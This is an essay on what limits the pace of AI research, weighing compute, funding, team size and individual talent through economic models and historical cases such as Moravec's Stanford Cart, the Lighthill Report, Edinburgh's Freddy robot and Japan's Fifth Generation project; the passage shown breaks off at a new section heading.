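# What drives the pace of AI research: funding, team size or individual talent

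## The question, and what it means for an input to hold research back

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people use intelligence to do. One of its oldest goals is human-level AI, a system that could handle roughly the full range of human mental work. Progress toward that goal has been uneven since the 1950s, and people who study the field disagree about what sets the pace. Some point to money, especially the computing it buys. Others think the size and organisation of research teams matter more. Still others give most of the credit to a few unusually able or stubborn individuals, whose ideas then attract funding and staff.

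John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave the field its name, raised his estimate of what AI would require. His 1955 proposal was for ten people to work on it for two months in the summer, according to Stanford News (2011). The National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) repeats his later view that the workshop that followed, at Dartmouth College in 1956, did not accomplish much. In 1978 he said that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects (the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb), according to Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) gives another version, with 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. The decimals should not be taken seriously, but both versions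 include genius and money, and neither offers one as a replacement for the other.

In practice, the inputs are hard to separate. Money pays for both computers and salaries, so a richer laboratory usually has more equipment and more staff. A researcher with a reputation attracts grants and investors, so a project may owe its funding to one person. Projects that work also hire more people. Someone who looks at such a project five years later may conclude that its large team produced the good result, when the result came first and led to the hiring.

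Progress toward human-level AI here means a gain in what systems can demonstrably do. A count of papers measures this poorly, because it rises whenever the field hires, even if no machine can do anything new. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many colleagues to redefine the field, sometimes in ways that left humans to do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. A demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of progress if people did the hard part beforehand.

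### Ten researchers and one computer

Suppose ten researchers share one computer. Each researcher needs a week to devise an experiment and interpret its result, and each experiment occupies the computer for one working day. The researchers could handle ten experiments a week, but the computer can run only five, so the laboratory completes five. Hiring ten more researchers would lengthen the queue without raising that number, while buying a second computer would let the original ten researchers complete ten experiments a week.

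The computer is the binding constraint in this laboratory, meaning the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time, while more of the others would add little. If the laboratory had ten computers instead of one, they could run fifty experiments a week, but the ten researchers would still prepare only ten, so eight computers would stand idle and an eleventh would add nothing. Another researcher, who would have added nothing when there was only one computer, would now add one experiment a week, as would each further researcher up to the fiftieth. The constraint would have moved from computers to researchers, although nobody in the laboratory had become less able or worked less.

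An input can therefore be essential without being the one that holds research back. The laboratory with one computer could have produced nothing without its researchers, but adding more of them did not help. Evidence that slow computers held back a project in 1975 does not show that the researchers' ability was unimportant to it. The input that limited research in 1975 also may not be the one that limits it in 2026.

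The example also leaves out the quality of the experiments. If one of the ten people can tell in advance which five of the ten proposed experiments are worth running, the laboratory loses little by having a single computer. This skill is called research taste, and it is one way an able person can reduce the need for more computers.

### How the inputs combine

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. For AI research, the usual inputs are research labour (the work of researchers and engineers) and compute (the computation available to a project). The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output changes when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.4, ten per cent more researchers would bring roughly four per cent more progress.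 In the laboratory with one computer, the elasticity is zero for researchers and one for computers, and with ten computers these values are reversed.

Complements are inputs of little use without each other, as researchers and computers are in the example. Substitutes can replace each other. Most real pairs lie somewhere between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). One input can hardly replace the other when σ is near zero, but can do so readily when σ is above one. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets up a small case that gives technology and human skill equal weight and then doubles the efficiency of the technology. If the two start out equal, the doubling raises output by a third when σ is 0.5 and by almost half when σ is 5. The difference is much greater for larger changes. If the technology becomes a hundred times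 as efficient, output does not quite double when σ is 0.5, but grows more than fortyfold when σ is 5.

There is disagreement about which description fits AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give an argument for each. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones and trying ideas at small scale, which makes the two inputs substitutes. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and if only a large, expensive experiment can show whether an idea works, more thinking can't replace it. Both arguments are probably partly right, and much seems to depend on how well results from small experiments carry over to large systems.

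### Why twice the staff is not twice the progress

Research also faces a parallelisation penalty, which means that doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles progress. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least repeat the same process and make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work have only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only to the extent that somebody can split the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Some work cannot be split, because one experiment may have to finish before anyone can design the next. Variety among researchers also matters. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics may have moved faster with one Einstein and one Niels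 Bohr than it would have with a hundred copies of Einstein, who would all have shared the same biases.

A familiar example is Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating-system project, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Part of the reason is that newcomers have to learn the project before they become productive, a delay Brooks called "ramp up" time, according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. The rest of the reason is that the expected benefit of splitting the work grows with the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number, according to the dictionary entry *Brooks's Law*. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190. Brooks warned when he stated the law that he was oversimplifying outrageously, in a passage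 that *Adding Manpower* reproduces.

Economists who model research usually make weaker claims than Brooks did. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, each extra researcher still adds something, but less than the one before. Trammell proposes a ceiling that depends on the tools available for dividing and coordinating work. Better tools would raise it, though he thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. Brooks argued that extra staff made matters worse, but he was describing a project with a fixed goal that had already missed its deadline. The economists' weaker claims probably fit a whole research field better, because people who disagree can start separate projects. A single laboratory hurrying to finish one large system looks more like Brooks's case.

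### Talent and persistence

Claims about the importance of individuals often treat talent and persistence as one quality. Talent is the ability to produce results that most trained colleagues would not. Persistence is continued work on a line of research that funders or peers do not favour.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is a good example of talent. A contributor to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, credits him with opening and largely closing a subfield at once, which usually takes perhaps five to ten people and five to twenty years. The geneticist Barbara McClintock was also talented, but her story is mostly about persistence. In the 1940s she concluded from crosses of maize that some genetic elements change their position among the genes. Most of her field dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed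 it in the 1960s and 1970s, and she received the Nobel Prize only in 1983. Another contributor to the discussion points out that she could keep working because the Carnegie Institution had created a permanent post for her, with no teaching and no need to win her peers' approval for grants. Someone equally persistent but without a salary would have had to stop.

The distinction affects how a shortage could be addressed. Higher pay may bring talented people into a laboratory, but it does little for an unpopular line of research, which needs a funder willing to wait years without results.

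### How much later would someone else have done it?

The usual test of a person's importance is to ask how much later someone else would have done the same work without them. The opening post of *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* argues that a discoverer probably made little difference if others would have got there shortly afterwards. Albert Einstein considered special relativity ripe for discovery in 1905, given what Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out. His absence would probably have delayed general relativity for longer, since the only people who came close to it were arguably following his own work. Even a short delay can matter, though, if important discoveries have to come in sequence, because a person who brings one forward by a year then brings forward all the later ones too.

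Nobody can rerun history without Einstein to see whether his discoveries depended on him, so the evidence comes from simultaneous discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such inventions. According to Brooke's summary, the sociologist Robert Merton later held that these cases are the rule, and that a discovery has a single author only when the rivals came too late. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Those conditions are inputs too, and money can supply a good part of them.

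A list of examples doesn't show how common independent discovery is, however. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects more systematic studies. A 1966 survey of scientists and a study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 both imply a chance of roughly 2 to 3 per cent that a given project has a rival who independently gets the same result. Clancy calculates that if an abandoned idea had the same chance of being published by someone else each year, there would be a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody published it within twenty years. That would make most researchers hard to replace, at least as authors of their particular papers. But most papers matter little, and problems that everyone knows to be important attract more people. If that raised the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the chance of a twenty-year gap would fall to 12 per cent.

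Duplication is more common in counts of important work. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found multiple efforts behind 105 of them, with multiple successes or near-successes in 72. Given those figures, Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies have simultaneous or nearly simultaneous inventors looks too strong. Potter's larger number also includes ideas that nobody could yet build. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to file its own. Materials were the binding constraint, since those available at the time would almost certainly not have allowed a working transistor.

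Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a similar conclusion from citations. They treat highly cited papers that displace the same earlier paper as versions of one breakthrough. This is a generous standard, since two papers can displace the same predecessor and contribute quite different tools. There is also some reason for caution about such methods. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that of 80 highly cited candidates checked by hand, 64 were simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. Li and colleagues also grant that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, and the timing is most of what matters for a question about pace.

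Individuals seem hardest to replace when they work on ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Clancy argues that few people work on such ideas, so if one of them gives up, the next attempt may not come for a long time. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions of this type and still shows many duplicates, though he calls that weak evidence. An example from the Cold War suggests how long a gap can last. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in the United States could help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians opened up, he learned that they had done extensive work on problems of that kind.

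The test can also miss a field's dependence on talented people as a group. Lorentz and Poincaré were close behind Einstein in 1905, which suggests that physics could have managed without him but doesn't suggest that it could have managed without people of that calibre. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton himself treats the choice between a heroic and a social theory of discovery as a false one.

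### The limits of historical cases

Potter notes that less important inventions mostly go unrecorded, and the same is surely true of researchers who persisted for thirty years and turned out to be wrong. The contributor who told McClintock's story conceded that some or even most marginalised mavericks are crackpots. A collection of stubborn people who were right therefore can't be used to estimate how often stubbornness succeeds.

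Several inputs also tend to change at once. When a government doubles a laboratory's budget, the laboratory may buy a faster computer, hire staff and attract a better-known director within two years, while computers get cheaper for everybody. Statistical analysis does not automatically separate these effects. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four AI companies, and they warn that cause and effect may run in both directions between their variables and that growth in training compute accounts for much of the variation. A single case can be even harder to interpret. McCarthy planned for ten people and two months, and by his account little got done. That outcome could mean that the group was too small, the summer too short or the computers of 1956 too slow. Cases are more informative when one input jumped while the others stayed roughly constant, or when two projects pursued the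 same goal at the same time with very different resources.

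## Moravec's robots and thirty years of slow computers, 1960–1990

Hans Moravec, who spent the 1970s at Stanford University's AI laboratory trying to make a robot navigate by sight, claims that the computer behind a typical AI program hardly got faster between the 1960s and the late 1980s, even though the price of a given amount of computing fell about a thousandfold. If he is right, the period is fairly close to a controlled comparison, because the computer speed available to each program barely changed for three decades while the number of machines, and presumably of people using them, grew.

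### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's robot was an electric vehicle about the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to the mainframe computer that did all its computing. An earlier student, Rod Schmidt, had got it to follow an unbroken white line for about 15 metres at a slow walking pace for his 1971 thesis, according to *1960 – Stanford Cart*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. Moravec wanted it to cross a cluttered space with no line to follow.

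Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), describes how the Cart steered. The Cart stopped and took several pictures from different positions. Nearby objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the program could calculate each object's distance from its shift. It treated anything that stood far enough above the ground, but not too high, as an obstacle. It then planned a path around the obstacles, drove the Cart about a metre and started again with new pictures.

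The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. It completed several 20-metre indoor courses, each of which took about five hours and involved three or four swerves. Outdoors it avoided two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec attributed this partly to harsh light and partly to shadows that moved during the slow run. The slow computer therefore caused errors as well as delay, because the shadows would have moved less during a faster run.

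Moravec was short of computing power partly because of his choice of method. Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, and a planetary rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory both used laser rangefinders, which measure distance fairly directly. Moravec deliberately used less hardware and more computation. A better sensor could have replaced some of that computation, at least for simple tasks, but he expected that a robot with any sensor would need more processing once it had to extract more information from its surroundings.

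The delay also limited what he could learn. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) explained that the program needed several minutes for each camera frame and that he often had to process tens of frames to see whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. Many of his better ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, which meant days or weeks per test. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which required very little programming and was almost certain to help. Moravec had the idea and the skill to carry it out, but he lacked experimental compute, the computing power needed to test it.

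Moravec calculated the gap from the speed of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. The PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of a million points. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the PDP-10 about 1.6 million times too slow. He then reasoned that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and reduced the figure to 100,000.

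### One MIPS for thirty years

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) lists what AI laboratories paid for computers that ran at roughly 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. In the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful, they used $10 million machines. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. These are round numbers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars by the mid-1980s, and Moravec's 1978 essay gives about half a million dollars for a new PDP-10.

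When the price of a million-dollar computer falls to $100,000, a laboratory can buy one machine that is ten times as fast, buy ten machines of the old speed, or buy one machine of the old speed and return the rest of the money. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, argues that AI did a mixture of the last two between 1960 and 1990, so that lower funding and a larger number of machines used up the whole gain in computing power per dollar.

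Compute was scarce in AI because nobody would pay for more of it per project, even though faster machines existed. If a project in the late 1980s had still had a $10 million computer, a thousandfold fall in prices implies that the machine would have run at about 1,000 MIPS, roughly the speed Moravec gives for the supercomputers of 1990. In 1978 the largest scientific computers already ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 for about twenty times the price, but their heavy users were physicists and chemists. Moravec suspected that his colleagues avoided discussing the shortage because admitting that their machines were hopelessly small might have made AI look impractical and cost them their grants.

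The first problem with this account is that total funding may not have fallen. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" and thought that overall funding held up, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. The American military's Strategic Computing programme also brought new money in the 1980s. John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, said in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray 1989) that his military sponsors became more focused on the short term about 1970 and claimed to have abolished robotics, but that the work they paid for changed much less than their doctrines did. Stanford never dropped robotics. However, the freeze could have happened without a fall in total funding, because enough extra machines could have absorbed the gain by themselves.

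The other problem is that the chart shows power per machine, not per researcher. Moravec estimated in 1978 that each user of a shared PDP-10 got about a tenth of its power. Someone with a 1-MIPS workstation to himself in 1988 therefore had perhaps ten times the computing power of a PDP-10 user in 1975, although the chart would show both at 1 MIPS. That improvement is still small compared with a thousandfold fall in price.

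### From a white line to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) sorted thirty years of computer vision tasks by the computing power each needs to run in real time, to show what faster computers would have made possible.

| Computer speed | Vision task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey, as smart bombs and early self-driving vans did |
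| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse awareness of surroundings in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Schmidt's version of the Cart belongs in the first row, and the third describes Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's series of self-driving vehicles. Moravec's version was attempting what the fourth row describes with a computer from the first. If computing had been the only delay, a machine a thousand times as fast would have let it cover a metre in under a second, about walking pace. The last row is also extrapolated from slow programs. Some could already find objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS, and a thousandfold increase in speed would cut that to less than four seconds.

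Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion in each image and handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image. At ten images a second, that is 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

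The method is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and if it filled the square centimetre the ratio would be 30,000. A factor of three hardly matters, but the calculation also assumes that the rest of the brain does the same amount of useful computing per unit volume, and that researchers can write equally efficient programs for it. They had such programs for edge detection but nothing comparable for most of what the brain does.

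Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over the years. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at a trillion operations per second, or a million MIPS. His first calculation from the retina, in the mid-1980s, scaled up by the number of neurons and gave ten times as much. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons are usually much larger than retinal ones, and the result rose tenfold again.

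Moravec's forecasts also changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build the necessary computer in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In the 1978 essay he expected a million dollars to buy enough power within ten years. By the end of the decade he expected it to take twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. None of this money arrived. Computing also got cheaper more slowly than he had hoped. In 1978 he had assumed that its cost would fall a thousandfold in ten years, but by his later figures it fell about a hundredfold between the 1970s and the late 1980s. In the mid-1980s he stopped relying on a large project and estimated when an ordinary computer would be powerful enough. He first predicted that a $10,000 machine would be sufficient by 2020 or 2030, then revised this to a $1,000 machine by about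 2030. These dates are for hardware, and he expected people to develop the programs on these machines as they became more powerful.

### Chess as the exception

Chess programs were an exception to the freeze in computing power because the game's prestige attracted large computer companies and specialist machine designers, who provided hardware that other AI researchers did not get. In March 1977, while the Cart still needed minutes for each frame, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a machine about twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. Twenty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS. Moravec thought there were less visible exceptions in oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the returns justified the largest computers.

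This is probably his best evidence, because it compares two parts of the same field in the same years with very different budgets. Only chess, which had the faster computers, reached the top human level. But chess programmers already knew what they wanted to compute. Their programs searched through possible moves, and faster computers let them search more. Moravec also gives some credit to a few good ideas and to stored openings and endings, alongside a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Prestige also attracted talented people to chess, so it had plenty of talent as well as compute.

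The champion chess machine's ability did not carry over to other tasks either. Early researchers had expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate that the brain's computing power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is about a thirtieth of that, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weak because he offers no independent measurement of that efficiency.

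### McCarthy and the missing Einsteins

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, disagreed with him. As Moravec remembers it, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was more careful in an early statement that Guillén Torres quotes. He granted that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's more complex functions, but he thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, took a similar position in 1961. He said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but still thought it possible.

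The quip about Einsteins and the Manhattan Project comes from this side of the argument. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find is a 1977 article in which McCarthy said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy added that the Einsteins should come first, and that he believed it would take five to 500 years. The version with Maxwells and Faradays is usually dated to 1978, but neither name appears in the words Muehlhauser quotes. Moravec's version, written down in 2004, has two Newtons, three Einsteins and no Manhattan Project.

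In 1977, McCarthy thought that AI was limited mainly by a lack of ideas and that money would become useful later. Moravec wanted powerful computers first, because they would help people find the ideas. He compared the problem to building aircraft, writing that flight without enough engine power is heartbreakingly difficult and that people refine their aerodynamics best after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

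McCarthy told Aspray that he set up a large project partly to get a large computer, and that the machine, a PDP-6, cost about as much as 30 man-years of work. His group had already run into the limits of a smaller computer. He told Nilsson (2007) in *Oral History of John McCarthy* that a program had proved that the first player wins a version of the board game kalah with three stones in each pit. The first player also seemed to win with four, five or six stones, but the computer was not powerful enough to prove it. McCarthy and Moravec therefore agreed that a lack of computing power could hold research back, but disagreed about whether it was what held back human-level AI.

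### What changed after 1990

The computing power available to AI researchers began to rise about 1990, when they started getting faster machines instead of cheaper ones. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. Within a few years, robots were driving long distances and programs were reading print and transcribing speech. This timing supports Moravec, who argued in the 1970s that slow computers were holding AI back, long before anyone could test the claim on faster ones.

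The methods changed in the same years, however. In the late 1980s, when computers ran at about 10 MIPS, the good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec attributes this change to computing power too. He argues that a program that weighs many hypotheses has more parameters than a programmer can adjust, and that a slow machine could not have run it. He is partly right, but a faster computer does not by itself provide a learning method or the examples to learn from.

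Speech recognition shows how hard the inputs are to separate, even when one person leads the work throughout. Raj Reddy began in the 1960s on Stanford's small PDP-1, with a thesis topic that McCarthy had suggested. In 1992 his group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could handle several thousand words from arbitrary English speakers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, and it used statistical tables learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. By then Reddy had been working on the problem for about three decades. This success could support Moravec's view, McCarthy's, or the view that progress comes from persistence.

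Who was right seems to depend on whether a program for the task already existed. Moravec was right about the Cart, because its program worked, though slowly and not very reliably, and a faster computer would have improved it at once. No such program existed for common-sense reasoning, and in 2007 McCarthy still considered the problem of representing common-sense knowledge unsolved, or at best partly solved. He was probably right that a thousand times more speed would not have fixed the programs of 1977. Moravec partly conceded this in his thesis, where he wrote that a robot servant or automatic car would need both methods and processing power that did not yet exist.

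Moravec would reply that more computing lets researchers try more methods, and the Cart tests he could not run support him. One man's chart and recollections are not enough to establish how large this effect is, and economists have since tried to estimate it statistically.

### The twenty-million-dollar machine

Moravec was clearly wrong about how much people would pay for computers to develop AI. In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but did not expect AI researchers to get them. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real people were available for much less. In his view, machines with human-like performance would make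 economic sense only when the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000.

This was still a fair description of robotics in 2004. Virginia Tech had by then built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, and it did more than 10 trillion operations per second. But the robotics company Seegrid was building vehicles whose onboard computers did about a billion operations per second, which Moravec rated as the brainpower of a guppy.

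In 2025 and 2026 the largest American AI companies spend far more than twenty million dollars on the computing for a leading model. Moravec had already given their reason in his 1998 article. He pointed out that robots, unlike animals, do not have to learn individually. A large computer at the factory, perhaps a supercomputer, could do the training once, and the manufacturer could copy the result into any number of cheap machines. The cost of the large computer should therefore be compared with the value of all the copies, since twenty million dollars spread over a million copies is only twenty dollars each.

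The mistake makes a large difference to his dates. Twenty million dollars is 20,000 times the $1,000 he thought a machine's brain should cost. He believed computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate a 20,000-fold improvement takes about fourteen years. A buyer with twenty million dollars could therefore have had the same computing power that much sooner.

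## Government funding cut and expanded, 1973–1993

Governments provided most of the money for AI research in these decades, and three of them changed their spending abruptly. Britain withdrew much of its support for basic AI research after a hostile review in 1973. Japan began a ten-year national project in 1982. A year later DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, announced a programme that would cost about a billion dollars. The effect of funding is easier to see in sudden changes like these than in slow growth, because the researchers and their ideas stay much the same at first. But each government also changed what researchers were supposed to work on, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

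### Thirty-nine days on artificial intelligence

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, also wanted expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, for an independent opinion. The opinion may not have been entirely independent, since *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill beforehand. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the opinion and charged £491.40.

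The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill thought that work on automating particular tasks and on using computers to study the brain had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He mainly criticized the work between these two areas, which he called building robots and which included research on general problem solving, language and vision. He doubted that this work connected the other two areas, and therefore that AI was a single field.

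Lighthill attributed the disappointments mainly to the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as its task gets larger. For example, a robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a billion nine-step plans. The thousandfold gain in computer speed that Moravec thought would transform robotics would therefore have let this robot check every plan of nine steps instead of six in the same time. Lighthill thought programs escaped the explosion only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the task, and that most of the intelligence was then the programmers' own.

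If Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, neither money nor faster computers would have helped much, because nobody had a general method worth running on them. The general problem solvers of the time did fail in this way. But the same argument would apply to chess, which also has a combinatorial explosion. Lighthill found the chess programs of 1972 discouraging because the best played like English county club players, yet faster computers later took such programs to the top level of play. A program can beat a person without examining every line of play. Lighthill also wrote that the large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", a judgement that looked much worse 25 years later.

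### What Lighthill's critics thought was scarce

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill attacked was basic research on which the rest of the field depended. But he thought most of the people doing it in Britain were about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to justify spending £1 million at once. He recommended sending good young people to America and giving five to seven years of generous support to any individual in Britain who could make a real contribution.

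On this account, a shortage of talent was the main limit on research, but Sutherland did not think Britain could fix it without equipment. He thought American researchers would not come to Britain, and British students would be discouraged from returning, unless the country had PDP-10s that could run their existing programs.

Donald Michie, who led the robot research at Edinburgh, rejected the claim that British work was doing badly, pointing out that the American effort was at least twenty times as large. He also wanted a PDP-10, mainly for the growing stock of AI software that American laboratories had written for it. With an equally fast British computer, his group would have had to rewrite all of that software. Part of the apparent shortage of computing was therefore a shortage of other people's programs, which a small country could not easily produce for itself.

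Edinburgh also had organisational problems before Lighthill arrived. Its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception had brought together Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins in the late 1960s. Gregory left in 1970. Michie and Longuet-Higgins quarrelled about administration and access to computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department, as Bushell describes. In his published reply to Lighthill, Longuet-Higgins agreed with him on most points but had some sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research. He left for Sussex in 1974.

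### Freddy and its builders

Freddy, Edinburgh's assembly robot, had a video camera and a mechanical hand. Its second version, which ran from 1973 to 1976, could build toy wooden models from a heap of parts. *The Versatile Assembly Program*, a recollection by one of Freddy's builders, describes how the team tipped the parts of a toy car out of a box for the robot to find and assemble. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) explains that if some parts hid others, Freddy could move them apart until it recognised them.

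Freddy was extremely slow, taking about 16 hours to assemble a toy car and boat, according to National Museums Scotland. Its main computer initially had less than 200 kilobytes of memory, and the team had to design the robot, the vision system and the programming system themselves, according to the University of Edinburgh. Like Moravec's Cart, Freddy badly needed a faster computer, but its builders were less sure than Moravec that speed was the answer. The amount of computation required for their work on assembly also grew explosively. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* records the resulting question of whether the problem needed far more powerful computers or an undiscovered method that required less computation.

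Lighthill's role in ending this work is surprising, because he considered factory assembly one of the most promising areas of automation and mentioned a £40 million Japanese programme devoted to it. Michie's reply suggests that Lighthill visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot. Freddy II's main results came after Lighthill had finished writing his report.

His report did not close the project at once. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories*, the robot later got the use of a shared DEC-10, the kind of machine Michie had asked for, and Edinburgh kept the robot until 1980, when it was replaced with a commercial arm. Edinburgh lost people more than equipment. In 1974 the university set up a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate unit. Williams and colleagues report that the department had only four academic staff by 1979. At least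 nine people had worked on Freddy. The comparison is loose, since not all nine were academic staff and Michie's unit was separate, but the decline was clearly severe. Some of Freddy's builders later developed a language for describing assembly tasks to robots. Others left, including Chris Brown, who later worked at Rochester in the United States.

Lighthill disagreed that he had done harm. According to a letter Agar quotes, he claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report, with Michie moved to the sidelines, had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. His claim has some merit, since the small department did good work, including a widely used compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. But also in 1982, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in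 1973, jointly recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests he thought four people were not enough.

Britain restored funding in 1983, about ten years after the cut, through the Alvey programme, its response to Japan. Edinburgh expanded quickly. Researchers could restart the work partly because a few had stayed and partly because others abroad had carried on.

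### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992. The project focused on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, and on parallel machines that would draw many such conclusions at once. Some of the underlying ideas came from Edinburgh, where Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner had published a method of automatic reasoning in 1971. A restricted form of this method became the basis of Prolog. Britain had cut funding for the field that produced the method, then restored the funding when Japan began to build on it.

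The Japanese project built working parallel machines, but they did not replace conventional computers as the project's name implied they would. This is poor evidence that money cannot speed up AI, because the project spent its money on one style of programming and one type of hardware. If either was a poor choice for general intelligence, a larger budget would only have produced more of it. The project's most visible effect was probably on other governments. Fear of falling behind Japan helped DARPA's managers obtain their billion dollars, although there was no sign of a matching increase in new ideas from American researchers.

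### A plan with chips at the bottom and weapons at the top

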